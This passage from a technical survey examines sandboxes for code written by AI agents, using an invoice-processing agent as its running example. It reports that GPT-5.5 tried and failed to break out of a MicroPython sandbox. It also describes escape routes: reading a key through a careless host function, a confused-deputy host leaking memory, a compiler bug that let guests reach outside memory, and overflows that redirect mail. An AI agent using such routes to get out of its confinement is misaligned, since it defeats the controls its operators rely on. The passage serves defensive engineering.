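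With this arrangement, a bug like Monty's would not be enough to escape. A snippet that took over MicroPython would control the block of memory that wasmtime set aside for the interpreter, but the mail key is stored outside that block. To reach the key directly, the snippet would also need a flaw in wasmtime. The safety of the harness's memory therefore no longer depends on MicroPython and the 78 lines of C being correct.

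The second layer does not prevent misuse of the host functions. A snippet that controls MicroPython can call `send_mail` with any arguments, so the check on recipients has to run on the host, outside the WebAssembly program. If the C code has a fatal flaw, a corrupted interpreter could return a false total or make calls that are not in the snippet's Python. Willison is therefore too optimistic when he writes that the worst outcome of such a flaw is that execution fails with an exception.

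Willison had AI models write the package and doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. GPT-5.5 tried to break out and failed, but that is weak evidence that a stronger model or a patient person would fail too. The same layering works for other interpreters. Willison had earlier compiled Monty to WebAssembly, as described in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026).

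### Microcontrollers and a machine-checked interpreter

On a chip without memory protection, the interpreter can't be isolated in a separate process, so its own correctness matters more. In *Femto-Containers*, Zandberg, Baccelli and colleagues (2022) designed a sandbox for such chips and built it for RIOT, an operating system for devices whose entire memory may be tens or hundreds of kilobytes. The sandbox runs small functions from several parties on one device, and its threat model allows for any of them to be hostile.

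The guest is a program in eBPF, an instruction set for small programs that Linux can load into its kernel. Before the program first runs, a checker inspects its instructions. The interpreter then executes them one at a time, and whenever an instruction reads or writes memory, it compares the address with a list of regions the program may use. For example, a program that averages temperature readings might be allowed to write to its own working memory and read one buffer of measurements. If it tried to write anywhere else, the interpreter would stop it. The check does in software what the base and bound register did in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, except that it allows several regions.

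Programs can start only at points the firmware's developers chose in advance, and each runs in its own thread for a limited time. The design also guards against tampering with programs in transit to the device. It leaves the handling of network traffic floods to the operating system.

The interpreter is small enough for a mathematical proof. In an earlier project, CertrBPF, several of the same researchers specified an eBPF interpreter in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They derived C code from the specification and proved that the code preserves its isolation property, which is that a guest can't access memory outside its permitted regions. Zandberg and colleagues extended the verification to the checker that inspects programs before they run. They claim to guarantee fault isolation, meaning that a faulty or hostile program can't damage RIOT or another container.

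The CertrBPF guarantee depends on several assumptions. The proof covers C code, under the definition of C used by CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. If a different compiler translates the code wrongly, or the chip has a fault, the proof no longer describes what happens on the device. The proof also takes the list of permitted memory regions as given. If a developer lists a region that holds a key, the guest can read the key and the proof still holds. RIOT is also in the trusted base, because it runs at the same privilege level as the interpreter and could overwrite it. The functions that RIOT offers to guests are in the trusted base too, because their code can do anything.

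Zandberg and colleagues compared four runtimes on an Arm Cortex-M4 chip, using a program that computes a checksum of 360 bytes. The eBPF runtime they timed was rBPF, which their design extends, so its figures indicate the approach's overhead but don't measure the verified interpreter.

| Runtime | Program storage | Working memory | Loading time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled C, no sandbox | – | – | – | 27 µs |
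| rBPF (eBPF) | 4.4 KiB | 0.6 KiB | 1 µs | 2,133 µs |
| WASM3 (WebAssembly) | 64 KiB | 85 KiB | 17,096 µs | 980 µs |
| RIOTjs (JavaScript) | 121 KiB | 18 KiB | 5,589 µs | 14,726 µs |
| MicroPython | 101 KiB | 8.2 KiB | 21,907 µs | 16,325 µs |

The eBPF program ran about 79 times slower than compiled C, and the MicroPython program about 605 times slower. WASM3 ran the checksum faster than rBPF but took so long to load that its total time would be lower only from the 15th run. The eBPF runtime added about 8% to the 52.5 KiB of storage that RIOT needed, while WASM3 more than doubled it. A two-millisecond checksum is acceptable for a sensor that reports once a minute, but not for a motor controller that has to react within microseconds.

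None of this carries over easily to an agent that writes Python. Zandberg and colleagues could verify their design because it was only a few hundred lines of code. They estimate that verifying WebAssembly or MicroPython would involve hundreds of thousands of lines and far longer proofs. For now, the interpreters that are convenient for a model to write for have been checked through contests and code reviews rather than proofs, and the one with a proof runs programs about the size of a checksum routine.

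### What interpretation costs on ordinary computers

When an agent runs many short snippets, the time to start a sandbox can matter more than how fast the code runs inside it. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives measurements from September 2026 on an Apple M3 Max laptop chip. The first column of times is for starting a new sandbox and computing `1 + 1`. The second is for running ten short commands, such as defining a function and printing a report, in a sandbox that is already open.

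| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python's `exec()`, no protection | 0.1 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Monty, worker already running | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| CPython in WebAssembly, compiled in advance | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Daytona, a remote service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide, another WebAssembly build of CPython | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

These figures come from Pydantic, Monty's maker, and the second column favors Monty because it keeps its variables between commands. Pydantic ran the other sandboxes without a lasting session, so each new command repeated all the earlier ones, for 55 commands instead of ten. Willison's package shows that an interpreter in WebAssembly can keep its state, and a version of CPython that did the same would probably do much better in the second column. The first column is a fairer comparison, although Monty's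 worker was already running. Starting it as well takes about 5 ms.

The table doesn't show how fast Monty runs long computations. CodSpeed, a service that tracks software speed, recorded 39.6 ms for CPython on a test that builds a list of integers. CodSpeed's *monty-js* recorded about 47.5 ms for Monty on the same test, 20% longer. The figures come from separate runs of one small test, so they suggest only that the two run at roughly similar speeds. CPython is also an interpreter, so an agent that would have written Python anyway would already have had the large slowdown of interpreted code relative to compiled code.

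Missing libraries are a larger limitation. Monty offers only part of Python's standard library and doesn't let a program define new types based on the built-in ones. It also doesn't support third-party packages, so a model that has learned to analyse tables with pandas has to do without it. CPython in WebAssembly runs packages written purely in Python, but packages with parts in C, including many numerical ones, need a special build.

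A developer can fill such a gap with a host function, such as one that loads a spreadsheet and returns its rows. That function runs outside the sandbox with what Pydantic calls "your process's full authority". If a malicious file can trigger a flaw in the spreadsheet library, the snippet can trigger it by passing in that file. The trusted base therefore grows with each function the developer adds.

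Even the invoice agent's two functions need care. If `read_invoice` treats its argument as a file name, a snippet can pass it `mail.key` and get the file's contents without calling `open` itself. If the function instead accepts only invoice numbers from this month's list, the same request fails.

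## Compiler-inserted checks and what has been proved about them

Interpreters are slow, as the checksum test on the microcontroller showed. Software fault isolation instead runs the guest's machine code directly on the processor. Before the code runs, a compiler or similar tool adds instructions that keep the guest's memory accesses and jumps inside a fixed region. Most other instructions, such as additions and comparisons, can't reach outside the region, so they need no check and run at full speed.

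The guest is now compiled code. For the invoice agent, it could be a C library that extracts text from scanned invoices, or a Python interpreter and the snippet it is running.

### Confining stores and jumps

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues designed the technique for programs, such as databases, that load other people's extensions (*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, 1993). They divide a process's address space into segments, each made up of addresses that start with the same bits. An extension gets one segment for its code and another for its data.

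A store is an instruction that writes to memory. If a store has a fixed address, a tool can check the address before the program runs. Many stores instead take the address from a register, a small storage slot in the processor, and the tool can't always tell what the register will hold. The compiler has to add a check before each of these stores.

Segment matching compares the upper bits of a store's address with those of the guest's segment and stops the program if they differ. It takes four extra instructions and identifies the faulty store, which helps with debugging. Address masking takes only two extra instructions and replaces the upper bits with those of the guest's segment without checking them.

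Suppose the guest's data segment runs from 0x20000000 to 0x2FFFFFFF, and the guest tries to write to 0x7FFF1234, which belongs to the harness. The first hexadecimal digit after 0x identifies the segment.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Address the guest supplied | 0x7FFF1234 |
| AND with 0x0FFFFFFF, which clears the first digit | 0x0FFF1234 |
| OR with 0x20000000, which sets the first digit to 2 | 0x2FFF1234 |

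The write overwrites some of the guest's own data. The harness is safe, but the guest may then crash or report a wrong total. An address already in the segment would have come through unchanged.

A hostile guest could try to jump past the two added instructions, straight to the store. This would not let it write outside its segment, because the store takes its address from a register that the compiler reserves and only the added code can change. The register still holds an address in the guest's segment from the last time that code ran. Masking needs five reserved registers. Wahbe and colleagues found that reserving them slowed programs by only 0.4% on average on a processor with 32 registers.

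The compiler gives the same treatment to jumps whose destination comes from a register, such as function returns. The guest can leave its segment only through a table of fixed exits that it can't modify. Each exit leads to a trusted routine, where the harness can check a call to `send_mail`. The compiler also replaces any direct request to the operating system with a call to trusted code, which decides whether to allow the request. Together, these measures meet the two requirements for a monitor, that the guest can't overwrite it and can't jump past it.

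By default, the 1993 system did not check reads. The default protection is enough to stop a faulty extension from corrupting a database, but it would let a guest in the invoice agent read the mail key. An agent's harness needs the stricter version, which also masks reads and was much slower on the machines of the time.

### Instructions of varying length

Wahbe and colleagues worked with processors whose instructions are all the same length. On the x86 processors in most PCs, instructions range from 1 to 15 bytes. If a jump lands in the middle of one, the processor reads the remaining bytes as different instructions. For example, an instruction that loads the number 1,295 into a register can take five bytes, and its second and third bytes are also the code for a system call. A checker that only reads the program from the beginning would miss that system call.

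Computer scientist Greg Morrisett told The Register (2011) that there were too many possible readings of x86 code to check them all. *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (McCamant and Morrisett, 2006) describes a tool called PittSFIeld that controls where instructions can start. The tool divides the code into bundles of equal size and adds padding so that no instruction crosses from one bundle into the next. It also rounds the destination of every computed jump down to the start of a bundle. With 32-byte bundles, a jump to an address ending in 0x37 goes to the one ending in 0x20 instead. The processor can then enter the code only at points where the checker also started reading. The instructions that the tool adds to protect a store are in the same bundle as the store, so no jump can land between them.

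Google used this approach in Native Client, which ran compiled programs from websites inside the browser. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a design that combined software fault isolation with a runtime that handled all of the program's interactions with the system. A separate checker inspected each program before it ran. According to a patent on the checker, *Method for validating an untrusted native code module* (Chen, Harren and colleagues, 2015), it looked for forbidden instructions and confirmed that a valid instruction started at every required boundary and that jumps had valid targets.

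The original version of Native Client also relied on the memory segments built into 32-bit x86 processors, so it was not purely a software sandbox. Later versions, for ARM and 64-bit x86, confined memory in software. Padding made programs an average of 20% larger on ARM and 62% larger on 64-bit x86.

### A small checker in place of a trusted compiler

If the host relies on a compiler to insert the checks, a compiler bug could leave one out. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) reports that LLVM, a widely used compiler, has over two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that make it produce wrong output. The host can avoid relying on the compiler by checking the machine code just before loading it and rejecting any program that fails, such as one with a store the compiler didn't mask. This works even if the attacker controls the compiler, because the trusted computing base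 includes the checker instead of the compiler.

Yedidia's system, LFI, shows how small the checker can be. It was designed for 64-bit ARM processors, whose instructions are all four bytes long, so it doesn't need bundles. Each guest gets a region of 4 GiB whose starting address is a multiple of 4 GiB. A location within the region then takes exactly 32 bits, and one instruction can do the masking:

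```
add x18, x21, w1, uxtw
```

Register `x21` holds the start of the region, and `w1` is the lower 32 bits of the address the guest supplied. The instruction adds them and stores the result in the reserved register `x18`. The result is inside the region regardless of the upper bits of the guest's address. Many ARM instructions that read or write memory can do this addition themselves, so the simplest accesses need no extra instruction.

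The checker reads the program once, from start to finish, and applies three rules:

- Memory accesses and computed jumps must use a reserved register or a form of address that always stays in the region.
- Reserved registers may change only in approved ways, such as through the instruction above.
- Every instruction must be on a list of permitted ones, which excludes system calls.

Because each instruction is safe wherever the guest jumps from, the checker doesn't have to work out what the program does. Its core is 300 lines of Rust, excluding the disassembler (which decodes the machine code) and other supporting software, which Yedidia would like to reduce. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) describes a later checker of about 400 lines that processes more than 500 MiB of code a second.

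The trusted base still includes the runtime, which loads the guest and carries out its requests. LFI also needs the operating system to mark the guest's code as read-only, since a guest that could rewrite its code after the check would escape. The operating system does this when the program loads, and the guest and host then share a process without further help from the kernel.

A small checker can still be wrong. Google ran a contest in 2009 to find bugs in Native Client, and entrants found some. Morrisett was particularly worried about the checker, though by 2011 he called the system "pretty robust".

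### WebAssembly

In LFI, the guest arrives as machine code and the host checks it. In WebAssembly, the guest arrives in a portable format that has no way to express many dangerous operations, and the host compiles it to machine code. A WebAssembly version of the invoice guest could begin like this:

```
(module
  (import "host" "read_invoice"
    (func $read_invoice (param i32 i32 i32) (result i32)))
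  (import "host" "send_mail"
    (func $send_mail (param i32 i32)))
  (memory 16 256))
```

The imports are the host functions that the guest lists as required. WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server, so a guest with these two imports can affect the outside world only by calling them. The host determines which function each name refers to and can refuse to load a module that lists any others.

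The last line declares a linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. It starts at 16 pages of 64 KiB each, or 1 MiB, and can grow to 16 MiB. When the guest reads byte 5,000, the compiled code adds 5,000 to the block's real starting address, which is never exposed to the guest. As long as the compiled code keeps every access within bounds, the guest has no address that refers to the harness's memory.

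WebAssembly also restricts control flow. A branch can go only to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. Return addresses are stored outside linear memory, where the guest can't overwrite them. To call a function chosen at run time, the guest supplies an index into a table of functions and the type of function it expects. The compiled code stops the guest if the table has no such entry or the type doesn't match. LFI checks only that the target of such a call is inside the sandbox, so an LFI guest, unlike a WebAssembly guest, can jump into the middle of one of its own functions.

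The host functions need care, because WebAssembly passes them numbers. In this module, `send_mail` receives the position of a message in linear memory and its length. The recipient is always the accounts department. Before sending anything, the host has to check that the whole message is inside the guest's memory:

```python
def send_mail(position, length):
    if position + length > len(guest_memory):
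        stop_guest()
    deliver("accounts", guest_memory[position:position + length])
```

If the host were written in C and omitted the check, the guest could supply a huge length and make the host mail out part of its own memory, perhaps including the key. The host would be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Yedidia and Garfinkel point to RLBox, a tool that helps prevent this mistake in C++. It gives every value from the guest a special type, "tainted", and the host's code won't compile if it uses a tainted value without checking it first.

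### Bounds checks and guard pages

The compiler has two main ways to keep accesses inside linear memory. It can add a comparison before each access, which works on any processor but takes time. Or it can surround the memory with guard pages, which are addresses that have no entry in the page tables. An access to a guard page causes a hardware fault, which the operating system reports to the host, and the host stops the guest.

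Guard pages can replace the comparison completely if they cover every address that the guest could produce. In standard WebAssembly, an access has two parts, an index that the program computes and a constant offset in the instruction itself. Each is a 32-bit number, so neither can exceed 2³² − 1. The compiled code adds them as 64-bit numbers, so the sum can't wrap around:

index + offset ≤ (2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2

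Since 8 GiB is 2³³ bytes, every access starts less than 8 GiB from the beginning of linear memory. An access that starts at the last possible byte could run a few bytes further, so the host reserves 8 GiB plus a small margin. The reservation takes up address space but hardly any physical memory. Yedidia notes that 6 GiB can be enough, but with less than 8 GiB the compiler has to check the largest offsets explicitly.

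A process with 48-bit addresses has room for at most 32,768 reservations of 8 GiB, whereas LFI fits about 65,000 guests in the same space. Guard pages also need hardware that supports page tables, even though the guest and host run at the same privilege level. A WebAssembly engine on a simple microcontroller without page tables therefore has to check the bounds on every memory access.

LFI's masking wouldn't be a correct substitute, because WebAssembly requires the guest to stop when it accesses memory out of bounds. Masking would let it continue with the wrong data.

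### Fuel as an inserted counter

The fuel that limits Willison's MicroPython package is a counter that the compiler adds to the guest's code. The compiler knows how many instructions are in each stretch of code without branches, so it can subtract them all at once:

```
start of loop:
    fuel = fuel - 6
    if fuel < 0, stop the guest
    ... six instructions ...
    go back to start of loop
```

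Every loop and function contains a check like this, so the guest can't run for long without reaching one. The counter is outside linear memory, so the guest can't refill it.

One prototype coding agent uses fuel to limit how long every program the model writes can run. The agent has no shell, but the model can read and edit files, compile Rust programs to WebAssembly, and run them in wasmtime with access only to the directories named in the tool call. Each run gets 20 billion units of fuel by default, and each WebAssembly instruction uses roughly one unit. At a billion instructions a second, a program stuck in a loop would stop after about 20 seconds.

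A fuel limit always stops the same program with the same input at the same instruction, however busy the machine is, so failures are easier to reproduce than with a time limit. But fuel doesn't measure time spent inside host functions. A guest that waits an hour for a mail server uses almost none, so the harness still needs a time limit. Running out of fuel can also leave work half done, for instance if the guest has updated only one of two files that have to match.

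The prototype's security also depends on its Rust compiler, which runs outside the sandbox on source code that the model wrote. Rust source can make the compiler copy other files into the compiled program, so a harness with secrets on disk should restrict which files the compiler can read.

### What the proofs cover

Researchers have proved theorems about several parts of these systems, starting with the checkers. McCamant and Morrisett produced a machine-checked proof that any program PittSFIeld's checker approves will obey its safety policy. RockSalt, from 2012, is a similarly verified checker for Native Client's rules on 32-bit x86, and University of Washington course notes list the two together as examples of a "verified verifier". Theorems of this kind take roughly this form:

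> If the checker accepts program p, then in every run of p, each write goes to p's data region and each jump goes to p's code region or a permitted exit.

This result is strong because it covers every program, including ones that a capable model writes specifically to defeat the checker. It assumes that the mathematical model of the processor matches the real chip, that the host loads the program correctly, and that the functions behind the exits are safe. It covers only the instructions' intended effects, so it doesn't rule out leaks through side channels such as Spectre.

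VeriWasm applies the same idea to machine code produced by a WebAssembly compiler. This is harder than checking LFI's output, because an optimizing compiler may remove checks that its analysis shows are unnecessary, and the checker must then confirm that removing them was safe. Yedidia describes VeriWasm as slower and more complex than LFI's checker, and tied to one compiler, Cranelift. As of 2024, nobody had made the approach work with a compiler as advanced as LLVM.

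WaVe is a WebAssembly runtime whose developers verified that its host functions for files and networks stay within the guest's memory boundaries and follow the host's access rules. The proof doesn't cover host functions added to the runtime, so the firm's `send_mail` would need its own proof.

The compiler is much harder to verify. Cranelift generates the machine code for wasmtime, and *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) gives their combined size as around 750,000 lines of constantly changing code. That project was designed to prevent programs from leaking secrets through timing, and it checked Cranelift's output because checking the compiler was infeasible.

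Others have verified lowering, the step in which Cranelift chooses machine instructions for each operation and where some of its worst bugs have occurred. *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a bug in the lowering for 64-bit x86. When a program multiplied an index by a power of two, the result should have wrapped around at 32 bits. Cranelift instead did the multiplication in 64 bits as part of the address calculation, so the result could be far larger than any valid index, and the argument that every access stays below 8 GiB no longer held. A guest in wasmtime could read and write memory 6 to 34 GB away from its own. The flaw received a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

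VanHattum and colleagues built a tool called Crocus to catch errors like this. Cranelift's developers write lowering as a list of rules, each replacing one pattern of operations with another. Crocus translates both sides of a rule into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to search for an input that makes them differ. If no such input exists, the rule is correct.

An example is rotating an 8-bit number, which shifts its bits along and moves any that fall off one end to the other. Rotating 00000001 right by one should give 10000000. Cranelift keeps 8-bit numbers in 64-bit registers, so a rule that used the processor's 64-bit rotation would move the 1 to the far end of the register, leaving 00000000 in the eight bits that hold the number. Crocus would report 00000001 as a counterexample.

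Crocus verified the rules for WebAssembly 1.0's integer operations on 64-bit ARM. It also reproduced the x86 escape bug and found two previously unknown bugs. It couldn't handle instructions that read or write memory.

*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) went further with a tool called Arrival, which covers nearly all the ARM rules that core WebAssembly can reach, including memory and floating-point operations. Arrival combines rules that Cranelift applies one after another and checks the result. It proved 10,807 such sequences correct and can verify 97.8% of them in 11 minutes, quickly enough for Cranelift's developers to rerun it whenever they change the rules.

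Arrival also found a bug in code that Crocus had verified. Dividing −128 by −1 gives 128, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number, so the program should stop, but Cranelift's code returned a wrong answer. The bug couldn't affect WebAssembly, whose integers have at least 32 bits, but it shows how much a proof depends on its specification. Crocus's users had described the processor's instructions by hand. Arrival derives 93% of its descriptions from Arm's official specification, which removes many chances for error.

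Even so, Arrival proves only that the ARM instructions do the same thing as the operations Cranelift started with, not that wasmtime confines its guests. If an earlier stage left out a bounds check, the instructions will omit it too. The proof also excludes most of Cranelift's optimizations, the stages after lowering, the rest of wasmtime, and the rules for x86, where the escape bug occurred. Developers still rely on testing for the unproved parts. *CLIR* (2026), for instance, presents a way to search Cranelift for bugs using large numbers of generated programs.

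For confinement alone, a verified checker is better evidence than a partly verified compiler. Its proof establishes confinement for any program the checker accepts, and doesn't have to change when the compiler does.

### What the checks cost

The table shows average slowdowns relative to the same programs run without a sandbox. Wahbe and colleagues used 16 C programs on the DECstation and 14 of them on the Alpha. SPEC is a standard set of demanding programs, such as compilers and video encoders. Wasmtime, WAMR and Wasm2c all run WebAssembly.

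| System | Accesses confined | Benchmark | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues, 1993 | writes, jumps | C programs, including SPEC 92 | DECstation 5000/240 | 4.3% |
| | | | DEC Alpha 400 | 4.3% |
| | reads, writes, jumps | same | DECstation 5000/240 | 21.8% |
| | | | DEC Alpha 400 | 17.6% |
| Native Client, later versions | writes, jumps | SPEC 2000 | ARM and 64-bit x86 | roughly 5–7% |
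| LFI, 2024 | reads, writes, jumps | 14 programs from SPEC 2017 | Apple M1 | 6.4% |
| | | | Google Cloud T2A (ARM) | 7.3% |
| LFI, 2025 | reads, writes, jumps | SPEC 2017 | 64-bit ARM | 6.9% |
| | | | 64-bit x86 | 7.1% |
| WAMR, 2024 | reads, writes, jumps | 7 programs from SPEC 2017 | Apple M1 | 18.2% |
| | | | Google Cloud T2A | 22.3% |
| Wasm2c, 2024 | reads, writes, jumps | same 7 programs | Apple M1 | 37.5% |
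| | | | Google Cloud T2A | 40.7% |
| Wasmtime, 2024 | reads, writes, jumps | same 7 programs | Apple M1 | 67.1% |
| | | | Google Cloud T2A | 47.0% |

Protecting reads used to be the slow part of software sandboxing. LFI does it with about a third of the overhead it had in 1993, largely because ARM's memory instructions can mask addresses themselves. LLVM, which now includes LFI, still lets developers turn off read protection, and Yedidia and Garfinkel measured a slowdown of only 1.6% on ARM with it off. A harness that keeps keys in memory should leave read protection on.

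The WebAssembly figures come from Yedidia, who developed LFI, and cover only the seven programs that WebAssembly could run. They measure the engines of 2024 on their faster settings, with guard pages instead of explicit checks. Some of the gap comes from WebAssembly's stricter rules. When Yedidia removed a feature of Wasm2c that ensures out-of-bounds accesses always stop the program, Wasm2c's slowdown on the M1 fell from 37.5% to 20.8%. Wasmtime was slowest because Cranelift optimizes code less than LLVM does. That also makes Cranelift smaller, at about 200,000 lines, so it adds less code to the trusted base.

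All these slowdowns are small compared with an interpreter's. But Python code written by a model still needs an interpreter, so the sandbox's slowdown is added to the interpreter's. Yedidia and Garfinkel show that running an interpreter inside LFI is easy to set up, at least for Lua, another scripting language. They built the ordinary Lua interpreter for LFI by changing one compiler setting.

The main saving over a separate process is in calls between guest and host. On the DECstation, such a call took 1.11 microseconds, compared with about 205 for a round trip between processes through the operating system. Wahbe and colleagues give a formula for whether this makes up for the slower guest:

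savings = (1 − r) × t_c − h × t_d

Here t_c is the share of time the program would spend on calls between processes, and t_d is the share in guest code. The slowdown of guest code is h, and r is the cost of a software-only call divided by the cost of a call between processes. On the DECstation, r is about 0.005. If a program spends all its remaining time in guest code, software isolation is faster once calls take up more than about 4% of the time. Protecting reads raises h from 4.3% to 21.8% and the threshold to about 18%.

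When the POSTGRES database ran four queries on geographical data, it called its extensions between about 61,000 and 1.4 million times per query. Software isolation slowed the queries by 1.7% to 5.7%, while Wahbe and colleagues estimated that running the extensions in separate processes would have slowed them by 19% to 39%.

An agent with one user is unlikely to gain much from avoiding process switches. On a Pixel 7 phone, Yedidia and Garfinkel measured 23 nanoseconds for a call into an LFI sandbox and about 6,800 for a switch between processes. A snippet that ran in a separate process and made 1,000 host calls, with two switches for each, would spend about 14 milliseconds switching. The model's next response will usually take far longer. The saving matters much more to a company that hosts thousands of guests on one server, or to a program that calls a sandboxed library for every character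 it draws.

### Memory bugs inside the guest

These methods protect the host from the guest but don't prevent memory errors inside the guest. Suppose the library that reads scanned invoices sets aside 40 bytes for the supplier's name and doesn't check the length. If an invoice contains a longer name, the library writes the rest over whatever comes next in its memory. The checks allow these writes because they all stay inside the sandbox.

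Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020) showed that WebAssembly can make such bugs easier to exploit than in ordinary programs. An operating system normally marks a program's constants as read-only and loads its parts at unpredictable addresses. Linear memory has neither protection, and the guest can write to any byte in it, so an overflow can change even text the programmer meant to be fixed. WebAssembly does keep return addresses where the guest can't overwrite them, which rules out one traditional way of taking over a program.

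The attacker's gain depends on the imports. If `send_mail` accepted a recipient from the guest, the overlong name could replace "accounts" with the attacker's address, and the library would mail the invoices to the attacker through a function it has permission to call. The version above always writes to the accounts department, so the attacker could only falsify the message. The firm could limit the damage further by giving the library its own sandbox with no access to `send_mail`, and fresh memory for each invoice so that one malicious file can't alter what the library reports about the next.

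## Checking agent code before it runs

In the invoice example, the message had already been sent when the interpreter reached the forbidden fourth line of the snippet. A checker that reads the whole snippet first can reject it before any line runs. Under this approach, called static enforcement, the host admits a program only if a checker can show from the code alone that no run will break the policy. LFI's checker does this for memory accesses and jumps. Type systems and proofs extend the approach to other rules, such as how each piece of code may use a confidential invoice.

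### References that code cannot forge

A type system classifies values, for instance as numbers, text or mail accounts, and rejects operations that a value's type doesn't support. In a memory-safe language, a program can't turn a number into a reference or read past the end of an array. It can reach an object only if it created the object or received a reference to it, so two programs can share an address space without page tables to separate them.

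Microsoft's research operating system Singularity, from the 2000s, ran its processes this way, with no hardware isolation between them. Each process had its own heap, the memory that holds its objects, and a process that sent data to another lost access to that data. Switching hardware protection back on slowed the team's test program more than the language's run-time checks did. *Evolving Operating Systems Towards Secure Kernel-Driver Interfaces* (Burtsev, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the same separate heaps and single ownership to isolate extensions from a kernel.

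A memory-safe language can still give authority to all code. Any ordinary Python code can call `open`, for example. Object-capability languages remove this global authority, so code can use only what it is given. Mark Miller's language E follows this rule throughout. Joe-E is a subset of Java whose checker rejects features that would break it. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, and gives untrusted code no access to files or networks unless the host passes it in. Any of these languages would keep the key private inside the mail-only object suggested earlier for the invoice snippet.

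But a snippet that holds both a confidential invoice and a mail object can still put the invoice in an email. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that E and Joe-E enforce capabilities only at run time. Types in these languages don't record which capabilities a function can use, so a compiler can't certify that a function has no way to send anything.

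### Proofs supplied with the code

In 1997 George Necula proposed a more general scheme, proof-carrying code. The host publishes a safety policy and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The code's producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The host then works out the formula itself and checks each step of the proof with a small program, so it doesn't have to trust the producer or the tools that found the proof.

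The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, but the proofs can still be unwieldy. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) mentions ExoBPF, a project that tried proof-carrying code for Linux kernel extensions and disbanded after the proofs turned out to be very large.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux relies on static checking in its kernel, its most privileged code. Companies load eBPF programs into the kernel to route network traffic, monitor systems and enforce security rules. The kernel's verifier inspects each program as it is loaded, and the kernel usually compiles accepted programs to machine code. According to *BRF* (2023), a paper on testing eBPF, the verifier mainly prevents programs from running without limit, making invalid jumps or memory accesses, and leaking sensitive kernel data.

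The verifier works through the possible paths in a program and tracks what each register might hold. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, describe the five records it keeps for each number. Four are ranges with a minimum and a maximum, for the full 64 bits and the lower 32, each read as signed and as unsigned. The fifth marks every bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so 01x0 stands for 4 or 6. Here is how a range changes along one path:

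```
                      r1 is between 5 and 15
if r1 > 10:           r1 is between 11 and 15
    r1 = r1 + 10      r1 is between 21 and 25
    read buffer[r1]   safe if the buffer has at least 26 bytes
```

The ranges don't capture how two registers relate, so the verifier rejects some safe programs. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *n* bytes, and the second starts at byte *n* and may use the remaining 800 − *n*, so the program can't overrun the buffer. But the verifier has only a range of 0 to 800 for both the second record's starting point and its length. It calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

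False rejections can cause outages. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite one in which the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking tool, after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost connectivity. This happened because the verifier sometimes explored branches that no run could take. Its records for a register then contradicted each other, and it discarded the limits it had worked out, which could make safe code look unsafe. Their remedy checks whether any value fits all five records and skips the branch if none does. This adds 1.48% to the verifier's work on average, and Linux has adopted the remedy's central operation.

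Errors in the other direction are worse, because a verifier that computes too narrow a range may admit a program that reads or writes the kernel's own memory. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan and Shachnai, 2023) presents Agni, a tool that looks for such errors. Agni translates the verifier's C source into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for values that would fall outside the computed range. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* reports 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 kernel versions. Unrelated patches had since fixed all of them. In 5.19, the newest of those versions, six operations gave wrong ranges on their own, although the range analysis as a whole was sound.

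Keeping such a proof current is hard because the verifier keeps changing. Slides from the *Agni* talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference show that the solver took 2.5 hours for kernel version 4.14 and several weeks for 6.4, and did not finish for 6.5 to 6.8. Agni's developers cut this to minutes in most cases by splitting up the problem, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) abstract, and now run the tool regularly on new kernels. The proofs extend to version 7.1-rc1.

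The proofs cover only the range analysis. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody had comprehensively verified the whole verifier. The proofs also assume that each register has at least one possible value, so they do not cover the contradictory records on impossible branches.

### The case against kernel verification

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that the eBPF verifier "has become a liability". eBPF programs call helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code that the verifier doesn't check. Kernel developers add helpers partly to get around the verifier's restrictions, and a program that passes every check can use them to violate all the guarantees the verifier is supposed to give. Developers therefore put a lot of work into satisfying the verifier without getting the safety it is meant to provide.

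The objection about helpers is right, and it applies to every sandbox discussed so far. It is a reason to secure the host functions too, but extensions still need to be checked, because an unchecked one could do the same damage without calling a helper.

Jia, Qin and colleagues followed the argument with a replacement, *Rex*. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, and safety depends on the language's rules instead of the verifier's inspection of bytecode. This should end cases where the compiler accepts a program but the verifier rejects the result. Cai and colleagues object that Rex enlarges the trusted computing base, because the kernel must rely on Rust's runtime. Priya's *BeePL* (2025) presents a small language for extensions, with a machine-checked proof that well-typed programs are safe and a compiler that builds on CompCert.

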